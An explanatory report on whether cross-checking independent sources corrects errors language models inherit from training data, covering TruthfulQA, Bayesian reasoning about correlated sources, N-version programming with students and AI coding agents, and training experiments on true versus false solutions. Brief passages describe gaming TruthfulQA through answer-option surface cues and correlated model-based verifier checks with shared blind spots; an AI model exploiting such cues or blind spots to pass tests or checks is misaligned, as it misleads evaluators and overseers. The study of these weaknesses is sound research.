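# Whether cross-checking independent information sources reduces errors that AI systems inherit from training data

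## What errors do AI systems inherit from their training data, and what counts as a cross-check?

Large language models are AI systems that write by predicting text piece by piece from patterns in an enormous body of human writing. That writing contains misconceptions, superstitions, outdated facts and deliberately planted falsehoods, and models repeat some of these errors in their answers. Cross-checking means trying to catch such errors by consulting something other than the trained model, such as a document, a calculator, a photograph or a second model. Whether it works depends on the kind of error and on where the second source got its information.

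### How training rewards a common falsehood

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats the result as a model fitted to the distribution of its training text, so the model assigns higher probability to what is common in that text.

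This procedure scores a model on how well it predicts text, whether or not the text is true. *AI Deception* (2023) makes the same distinction: "Mimicking text is a different goal than accurately modeling the world." The standard training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually occurred. Suppose that 80% of the passages answering some question give a popular false answer and 20% give the true one. A model that splits its probability the same way has an average loss of about 0.50 (using natural logarithms), while a model that puts 80% on the true answer has a loss of about 1.33, so training favours the first model. If that model always outputs its most probable answer, it gives the false one every time. This example is simplified, since real models also respond to context and may answer differently after an encyclopaedic opening than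 after a chatty one, but they are still trained to match text.

In the second stage, post-training, developers use human ratings and other feedback to change how the model answers. Kalai and colleagues say this stage reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Presumably it works best on falsehoods that the raters recognise.

### Four kinds of false answer

An *inherited error* is a false answer that a model gives because its training data contained or implied it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, which training text often repeats although others had made electric lamps before him.

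A *fabrication* is a false answer that a model makes up, without a matching falsehood in its training data. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Presumably no website lists those dates for him, and the model produced them from little information.

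Language models would fabricate some statements even if every sentence in their training data were true. Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The same paper proves that the model's rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements. The classifier does badly on birthdays because no pattern links a name to a date, so 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. The resulting rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

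An *outdated fact* was true when someone wrote it down. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from researchers at Meta, gives the example of asking when the latest Summer Olympics took place. A model whose training text stops in September 2023 answers Tokyo, 2021, although Paris had held the Games by the time of the question. The result resembles an inherited error, but none of the original writers was wrong, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists outdated data and errors in the data as separate causes. The remedy also differs, because a newer source is usually enough to correct an outdated fact. Time-dependent questions also seem to be harder for models. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extends truthfulness tests beyond English, found that models did worse on them across languages than on questions of universal knowledge.

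An *imported error* is a false answer that a model takes from a source it consulted while answering. Bang and colleagues imagine a document saying that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model that read this document and then told a user, as fact, that Mars hosted the Games would have imported the error, even if it would have answered correctly without the document. Strong models can import errors too. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's scores on false claims rose after experimenters showed it deceptive evidence, and were higher after three rounds than after one.

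Errors in real answers do not always fit one category. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces false answers to pretraining, post-training and the moment of answering, with noisy, outdated or contradictory data as one contributor among several. A model trained on contradictory accounts of an event may produce a blend that no single text stated. The rough categories are still useful because a check that corrects one kind of error can leave another uncorrected.

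### TruthfulQA and its later history

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known attempt to measure inherited errors, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are highly likely given the training text. The paper contrasts these with errors that occur because a model failed to learn a task. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643, an error that was not copied from a human misconception.

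TruthfulQA asks questions that some people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The researchers tested their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model. Human judges then marked each model's answers, counting an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, even if it was only "No comment".

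On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the human. Larger models tended to be less truthful. The biggest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but uninformative answer about glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

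Lin and colleagues selected questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly, so some failures may have come from odd phrasing rather than imitation. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions in the same form. Larger models did better on these controls, as usual. Paraphrasing the original questions changed little, and larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse on them, even though the questions had not been filtered against those models. This is decent evidence that imitation caused a substantial part of the failures, though Lin and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out weaknesses tied to the meaning of the questions.

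The downward trend has not lasted. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, released a version in which the model picks between one true and one false answer. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was probably close to human level, although their human figure came from the older free-answer version. They also reported that more capable models now tend to score highest. They attributed this partly to post-training, but scores appeared to rise with size even in models that had only been pretrained. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, note that current models approach the human baseline on the two-choice version.

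It is hard to say how much of that rise reflects fewer inherited errors, because the benchmark is now much less trusted as a measure. Bang and colleagues called it saturated because its questions have entered training data. They also found that some of its official answers were wrong or outdated. One answer, that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, was false for a time after Thailand decriminalised the drug. When they reviewed a large Llama model's answers, they found that more than 200, about a quarter of the test, could have been correct even though the usual multiple-choice scoring had marked them wrong.

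The answer options also give away which answer is correct. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple test-taking rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the question. The two-choice version was meant to fix this, but Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, and it picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of its accuracy came from negation, which makes sense because the right reply to a superstition is so often "no". They released a cleaned set of 476 question pairs on which the same classifier falls to 52.2%. These results don't prove that leading models succeed this way. Evans and colleagues found that nearly all models did better with two options than with many, whereas models exploiting the extra options would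 be expected to do worse with two.

So a high score in 2026 is weak evidence that a model has shed the misconceptions of its training text in general, because post-training and public test sets would cover the famous ones first. A small test in *MRI-Eval* (2026) hints at what may remain in a specialist field. It put ten questions about common misconceptions in magnetic resonance imaging to five models. Opus 4.6 got all ten right, three others got nine and Llama 3.3 70B got eight, but all four models that made errors missed the same question. Ten questions are too few to support a statistic, but shared errors are the ones to worry about if one model is going to check another.

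### Channels, tools and verifiers

A *channel* is any route by which information about a claim reaches the system. Training text is the first channel. What a model can state from its trained weights alone is its *parametric knowledge*. A cross-check compares this knowledge with information from another channel.

Retrieved text is the most familiar source for cross-checking. In *retrieval*, a search component takes the user's question, finds matching passages in a document collection or on the web, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model's weights don't change, but it now predicts its answer from both the question and the passages. If a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, the result is a *knowledge conflict* that the model must resolve. In 2021, Lin and colleagues recommended retrieval only on condition that models can avoid unreliable sources.

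A *tool* is an outside program that the system can call, such as a calculator, a database or a code interpreter. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system uses only a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never fabricate an answer but would rarely be useful. Some tools also act as a *verifier*, a procedure that tests an answer by something other than agreement, for instance by running code or checking each step of a formal proof.

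Cameras and other sensors record the world directly, not through a written account, though a model still has to interpret the recording. Other models are the cheapest source to add, but they are also the most likely to have learned from the same web pages as the model being checked.

That last worry applies to every channel to some degree. Sources are *independent* when their errors are unrelated, given whether the claim is true. Counting sources is not enough to determine whether they are independent.

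### What a fair test needs

An experiment can show that a check corrects inherited errors only if it starts from questions that the model gets wrong because of its training data. A wrong answer alone does not establish that cause. The evidence is stronger if the answer matches a falsehood known to circulate in the training text, and if the model answers similar questions well, as in the TruthfulQA controls. Asking the same question repeatedly may also help identify the cause. DeepSeek-V3 gave a new birthday on each attempt, whereas a learned misconception would probably produce much the same answer each time.

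The source used for a cross-check must not derive from the same data the model was trained on. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. If a model learned a mistake from a Wikipedia article, checking that article again will confirm the mistake. A page that copied from the article has the same problem, even if it was published after training ended.

Finally, the experimenter has to count both the wrong answers a check fixes and the right answers it spoils, because the final score alone doesn't separate them. The *correction rate* is the share of a model's wrong answers that become right after the check, and the *overturn rate* is the share of its right answers that become wrong. Suppose a check has a correction rate of 40% and an overturn rate of 10%. On 1,000 questions, a model that starts with 700 right gains 120 answers and loses 70, for a net gain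 of 50. With the same check, a model that starts with 900 right gains 40 and loses 90, for a net loss of 50. With starting accuracy a, correction rate c and overturn rate o, the change in accuracy is c(1 − a) − oa, and the loss term, oa, grows as models improve.

Most factuality benchmarks fail the first of these requirements because they do not separate inherited errors from fabrications. Bang and colleagues say the field routinely conflates the two. They do not count a false answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data, while many other authors use the word for any factual mistake. SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual questions that draws about 80% of them from Wikipedia, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. An incorrect answer could be a misconception the model absorbed from its training data or a date it invented.

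The difference between facts a model failed to memorise and falsehoods it learned matters most for retrieval. If a model gives a wrong birthday because it didn't memorise the correct one, retrieving the accurate page it was trained on can fix the error. Retrieving the same page doesn't help if the model learned a falsehood from it. A retrieval system could therefore raise a benchmark score from 50% to 80% just by supplying facts the model hadn't memorised, without correcting any of its misconceptions.

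## Why should independent sources reduce error, and what does shared error cost?

A second source's repetition of a claim is evidence for it only if the source would have been less likely to make the claim had it been false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

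Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Each source asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One assertion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Three independent sources would all assert a true claim with probability 0.8³ and a false one with probability 0.2³. Their combined likelihood ratio is 64, which raises the original odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

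Suppose the second and third sources copied the first. Three assertions are then as probable as one, whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio stays at 4 and the probability at 50%. Someone who sees three pages in agreement can't tell from the count alone whether the claim's probability is 94% or 50%.

### Why agreement alone doesn't show dependence

Multiplying the ratios requires only that the sources' errors be independent. The assertions of good sources are still related, because they depend on whether the claim is true. In the example, a source asserts the claim 32% of the time on average (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). Once one source has asserted it, the claim is more likely to be true, so the chance that a second source asserts it rises to 50%, even if the two have had no contact.

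Shared mistakes are much better evidence of dependence than shared right answers. If a question has one right answer and 100 equally likely wrong ones, two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time will give the same right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.04% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 100). If one copies the other, the figures are 80% and 20%. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 1.25, and a shared wrong answer multiplies them by 500. Teachers use this reasoning when they find the same odd mistake in two exam papers, and methods for detecting copied data on the web use it too.

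The inference is weaker when one wrong answer is popular. Two authors who credit Edison with inventing the light bulb may have picked up the legend separately, but their agreement is still poor evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against confusing sources that don't influence each other with sources that are statistically independent. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but the voters may all have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same flawed method or sat in the same overheated room. Any such common cause makes them more likely to be wrong together.

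### The ceiling from a common origin

Suppose a false claim has probability c of reaching every source from a common origin, such as an old textbook that all later authors studied. Then if the claim is false, the probability that all the sources assert it is at least c, however many sources there are. That probability is at most 1 if the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio for unanimous agreement cannot exceed 1/c.

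With c = 0.1, agreement among sources that share an origin can multiply the odds by at most 10, however many of them agree. The claim in the example started at odds of 1 to 4, so their agreement can raise it to at most 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. If one source unaffected by the common origin also asserts the claim, and has the usual ratio of 4, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) proves the same limit for a system that releases an answer only if a series of model-based checks all accept it. Here, c is the share of wrong answers that the checks never catch. Even without such a complete blind spot, correlated checks do much worse than independent ones. In one worked case, half of the initial answers are right, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of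 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With the correlation, the figure falls to 95.3%, so the released answers contain about twenty times as many errors. The errors that survive the first checks tend to be the ones that this kind of check misses, so later checks are less likely to catch them. These figures come from a mathematical model that Han tested on simulated data, so they show how large the effect could be but don't measure it in deployed systems.

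The 1/c ceiling is also optimistic, because reaching it requires every source to assert the claim whenever it is true, and the sources in the example miss a fifth of true claims. If their overall rate of false assertions stays at 20% but half of it comes from the common origin, agreement between two sources raises the claim's probability to 59%. Three out of three raises it to only 56%, and ten out of ten leaves it at 21%, almost exactly where it began. Agreement among ten adds so little because they would all assert a true claim only 11% of the time, while the common origin makes them all assert a false one 10% of the time. If all ten had occasion to address the claim, as this calculation assumes, complete agreement between imperfect sources is a reason to look for a common origin.

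### Condorcet's jury theorem

Sources often disagree, and the simplest response is to go with the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. His theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group makes the majority more likely to be right, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

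If each voter is right 70% of the time, all three voters are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. Under the theorem, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 21.6% of the time and a majority of five is right 16.3% of the time.

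Both cases matter for inherited errors, because sources that are right about most questions can still be mostly wrong about a common misconception. Dietrich (2008) argues that Condorcet's two main assumptions, competence and independence, are not justified together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because votes become independent only once everything that influences several voters is held fixed, including any misleading evidence. When that evidence is misleading, voters are no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

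A small example shows how shared error limits voting. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time on five questions out of six, and 20% of the time on the sixth, where a misconception is widespread. Within each type of question, the sources are independent. Their average accuracy is 70%, as before, but a majority vote of three is right 76.4% of the time and a majority vote of five 79.5%. Adding more sources can't raise this above 83.3%, because a very large majority is right on the ordinary questions but wrong on the misleading ones. Voting improves the overall score by removing scattered mistakes, but it also makes the misconception more likely to win the vote. On the misleading questions, accuracy falls from 20% for one source to 10.4% for three and 5.8% for five.

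The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones, but rejects the stronger conclusion that huge groups are infallible. Its premise is that voters face favourable circumstances more often than equally unfavourable ones. That seems reasonable for general knowledge, but is much less safe for a set of questions chosen because people get them wrong, such as TruthfulQA.

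### The effective number of sources

Statisticians often summarise dependence with a correlation, r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If each source scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and its accuracy is p, then the variance of its score (how much it scatters around its average) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides this variance by n.

Correlation adds a term for every pair of sources. The sum of n scores has n variances of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p), and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

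p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent scores would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the *effective number of sources*, m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Nine sources with r = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more sources with the same correlation helps very little because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Real panels of language models may be about this redundant. Han cites a measurement in which nine model judges provided roughly as much information as two independent votes.

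The effective number describes averages, such as a temperature estimated from several sensors. It does not by itself determine how often a majority vote is right, because it depends only on how pairs of sources behave, while a majority of nine fails when five or more are wrong at once. Two panels can match on every quantity in the formula and still have majorities that are right at very different rates.

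Two panels of nine sources can have the same accuracy per source and the same correlation but different majority accuracy. Suppose that in both panels each source is right 70% of the time and the correlation between any two is 0.5, so the effective number is again 1.8. In the first panel, all nine copy a single source on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, and the majority is right 80% of the time. In the second, all nine are right on 7 questions out of 13, and on the other 6 each has an independent 35% chance of being right. The second majority is right only 62% of the time, which is worse than asking one source, because most sources tend to be wrong on the same large group of questions. A correlation averaged over all questions can't distinguish the two panels.

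### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers relied on separate sources of the same answer long before language models. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) traces the idea to Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that the best check on a calculation was to have separate people do it, preferably by different methods. In *N-version programming*, which Avizienis helped develop in the 1970s, separate teams write programs from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If each version fails on a small share p of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two of three versions fail on only about 3p² of inputs.

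In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the specification for a simple anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote their programs in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

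Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so local habits at one university alone do not explain the shared faults.

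Some of the shared faults look like inherited misconceptions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a line, considered an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Knight and Leveson attributed these two faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no fault that came from an unclear specification. They later added, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that programs could fail together even when their faults looked unrelated, because different faults could affect the same difficult inputs. Checking whether two sources make identically worded mistakes would miss that kind of dependence.

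### The defence of redundant software

Avizienis objected that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He argued that proper N-version programming required strict isolation of the teams, a controlled channel for their questions, and deliberate diversity in areas such as training, algorithms and tools. His group at UCLA had used such a process for an aircraft landing program and reported only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

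Knight and Leveson replied that they had isolated their programmers in the same way, some by 3,000 miles, and that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which in their view left little room for diversity. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs written under a method close to UCLA's. That study also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and one of Knight and Leveson's critics had taken part in it. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence, although they acknowledged that their result covered one small program and might not extend to others.

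The defenders had better evidence for their claim that redundancy still helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the 1986 data that a single version failed on about 698 inputs per million on average, while a vote among three failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. Multiplying the published failure rates as if the programs were independent would have predicted an improvement of more than 600-fold, so shared errors removed most of the expected benefit.

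It is less clear how far such a gain carries over to other cases. Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, suggested from the same data that several average versions may beat one good version, and that the advantage would probably grow as the versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues found no such pattern in the NASA data, where the gain from voting ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold depending on the operating conditions and tended to be smaller when the individual versions were more reliable. The errors left in better sources may therefore be no less correlated. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

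### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, run through five coding products, and had each one write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

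| Experiment | Programs tested | Inputs on which two or more failed | Expected if independent | Average failures per million, one program | Average failures per million, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, students | 27 | 1,255 | 127 | 698 | 37 |
| Ron and colleagues, AI systems | 48 | 429 | 115 | 387 | 131 |

The AI-written programs failed less often individually than the students' programs, but voting helped them much less, cutting failures about 3-fold on average, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs. Results varied widely between groups. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures, while some groups shared the same faults and gained little from voting.

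Using different programming languages did almost nothing to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Across all 48 programs, there were only 429 inputs on which at least two failed, so nearly all of them must have caused at least two failures in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Every program was written from that specification, so it could be a common source of mistakes, and adding a fourth language would presumably not have removed them. Avizienis had also recognised the danger of a shared specification when he suggested having separate teams write separate ones.

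## Does training on many documents already filter out falsehoods?

A training corpus is itself a collection of sources, many of which answer the same questions. Correct answers agree with one another, while careless mistakes differ, so training might favour the truth even without an outside check. Suppose 40% of the documents on some question give the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among twelve wrong ones, at 5% each. For a model that has learned these frequencies, the right answer is the most probable one. If the whole 60% shared a single falsehood, that falsehood would be the most probable answer instead.

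A stronger version of the hypothesis is that training gives true statements a higher probability than their share of the text. True statements fit together. In algebra, a few rules yield the right answer to every problem, whereas a random slip in one solution doesn't help predict the slip in the next. A model can learn the rules once but has to memorise each slip separately. By the same reasoning, a false rule that writers apply consistently should be about as easy to learn as a true one, so training should not filter it out.

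### Chess models that beat their teachers

An older experiment supports the voting effect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess. Each model saw only games by players rated up to a ceiling of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. When the models nearly always played their most probable move, those with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of around 1,500. They did not beat their ceilings when they picked moves at random in proportion to the learned probabilities. A model that copies a mixture of players in this way performs like their average, so it can't beat the best one.

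Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Weak players may play sensibly for many moves and then blunder, but different players make different blunders, so the good move can still be the most common one.

The model with the 1,500 ceiling did not rise above it. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player plays like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't play like a 2,000-rated player who makes them. Presumably the stronger players share more of their remaining mistakes, but the measure of variety can't confirm this, because players also vary less when they agree on good moves. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with simulated experts, again found that diverse training data helps a model surpass its sources.

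### A test with contradictory answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a single-author preprint, Krestnikov (2026) built training sets in which, unlike in chess games, it was known whether each error was random or systematic. Each set contained 5,000 mathematical problems (arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation), each appearing twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov trained models on these sets from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

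In one set, the wrong solutions contained random errors. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In the other set, the errors were *coherent*, meaning they followed one false rule for each type of problem. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer becomes 2x + 5.

The usual test of which solution a model favours compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This overstates the preference for truth when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 50% and divides the other 50% evenly among twelve wrong ones, because it can't predict which error will appear. The correct solution then has a probability of 50% against about 4% for any single wrong one, although the model gives truth and error equal weight overall.

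Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced for a problem. The *summed share* of the correct solution is

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training set scores 50%, no matter how many forms the errors can take. The table shows averages over four training runs.

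| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct solution wins a comparison with one wrong solution | Random errors: summed share | Coherent errors: summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution against random errors, 9 points above neutral. In the one-to-one comparison, the same model scores 37 points above chance. With a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the summed share at that size was almost the same, at 59.4%. So there seems to be a preference for the truth over random errors, but it is modest.

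The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favoured falsehood, because small models spread some probability over solutions that never occurred in training, which lowers the summed share. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. This effect could hide a weak preference for truth in the smaller models.

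Models of all sizes showed no sign of favouring the truth over coherent errors. The shares for coherent errors are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. For problems with solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov also tested a coherent falsehood on real text by replacing names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, for instance changing every "France" to "Japan". The models favoured the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons. The one-to-one comparison is fair here because each paragraph had just one false version.

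The correction to the usual test matters less to a user who sees only the model's top answer. Splitting the probability among many wrong answers helps the right one rank first, much as it did in chess. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% of test problems right, and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5%. Part or all of that gap could come from splitting, even if the models trained with random errors gave the right answers no more probability.

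### False patterns that a model can learn

Coherence may matter because it makes an error predictable. To test this, Krestnikov trained larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on multiplications with wrong answers chosen in different ways. In one version, a fixed table of ten offsets determined the error from the last digit of one number in the problem, so a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. In others, the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or on all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned. Each version used the same list of possible wrong answers for scoring, averaging about 17.5 per problem.

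| How the training set chose the wrong answer | Summed share of the correct answer, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers in the problem (never learned) | 54.8% |
| From three digits | 48.8% |
| From two digits | 49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% |

The same contrast between random and one-digit errors held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. A model still slightly filters out errors that follow a fixed rule if it can't work out the rule, so filtering seems to depend on whether the model can predict the falsehood from the question. Popular misconceptions are easy to predict because the question about the broken mirror, for example, is nearly always followed by the answer about bad luck.

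The shares below 50% are harder to interpret. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the one-digit rule selected, the correct answer's share was 65.1%. The low summed share came from probability on the other wrong answers, so the model may have been less sure of its arithmetic without shifting towards the false rule. The random and one-digit training sets also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at multiplication.

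Coherence doesn't guarantee that an error survives training. In a separate experiment, a false rule added the same constant to the first multiplication in every problem, but the correct solution still came out ahead, with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule left the rest of the solution correct, unlike the other coherent rules, but Krestnikov hasn't tested an explanation for why its results differed from theirs.

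Krestnikov started from the idea that training works like data compression, so models would reject a false system more strongly the more information it took to describe. The first version of the paper relied on an experiment that increased the number of competing false rules from one to two. The correct solution's win rate in one-to-one comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but the summed share stayed at about 48%. A second experiment, which made a single false rule more complex, also showed no rise in the summed share. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that preference grows with complexity, that coherent errors beat the truth, and that the preference for truth appears at every size. Compression could still explain the contrast between random and coherent errors, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

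Krestnikov also added verification steps that tied the false rules to other kinds of problem, and the smallest models then favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2%. A false rule may be easier to reject when it has to fit with other facts. But Krestnikov measured this only with the one-to-one comparison, so the increase may partly be another effect of splitting.

All of this evidence comes from small models, and almost all of it from artificial mathematics. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters and was trained on less than one full pass through its data. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. In real text, errors also differ from truths in style and source, which these experiments deliberately held constant.

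### Learning which sources are reliable

Differences in style and source could help a model favour the truth even when most documents are wrong. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models group writers into *personas* based on shared features such as a formal style and agreement with certain facts. If the writers in one group are usually truthful, a model that imitates them can give true answers on many topics, including some where a falsehood is more common.

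Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They trained it further on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after, while human judges rated 32% truthful before and 58% after. Training on ordinary trivia questions gave no such improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

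Joshi and colleagues acknowledged that a model can do well on TruthfulQA by learning to answer "no", which may explain part of the gain. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of more than 10 points on each figure. Training on false answers had a clearer effect on the same questions, cutting truthfulness to 31%. These results suggest that a model can carry a tendency to answer truthfully or falsely from one topic to another, but they are weak evidence that it can recognise truth.

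In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny model on equations from made-up sources, some of which used the wrong meaning for a symbol, such as subtracting where they should have added. When some sources were right about nearly every symbol and others wrong about nearly every symbol, the model used a source's reliability to predict its answers for a symbol it had never seen that source use. When each source was right about a different set of symbols, the model showed no clear pattern, and it even predicted false answers for the most truthful of the new sources. For a model to carry reliability over to new topics, the training text therefore has to contain a recognisable group of writers who are reliable across topics.

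The tiny model also kept the false answers. Joshi and colleagues could decode both the true and the false answer to an equation from its internal activity, regardless of which one it was about to give. If large models work similarly, post-training may change which answer they give without removing the falsehood from their weights.

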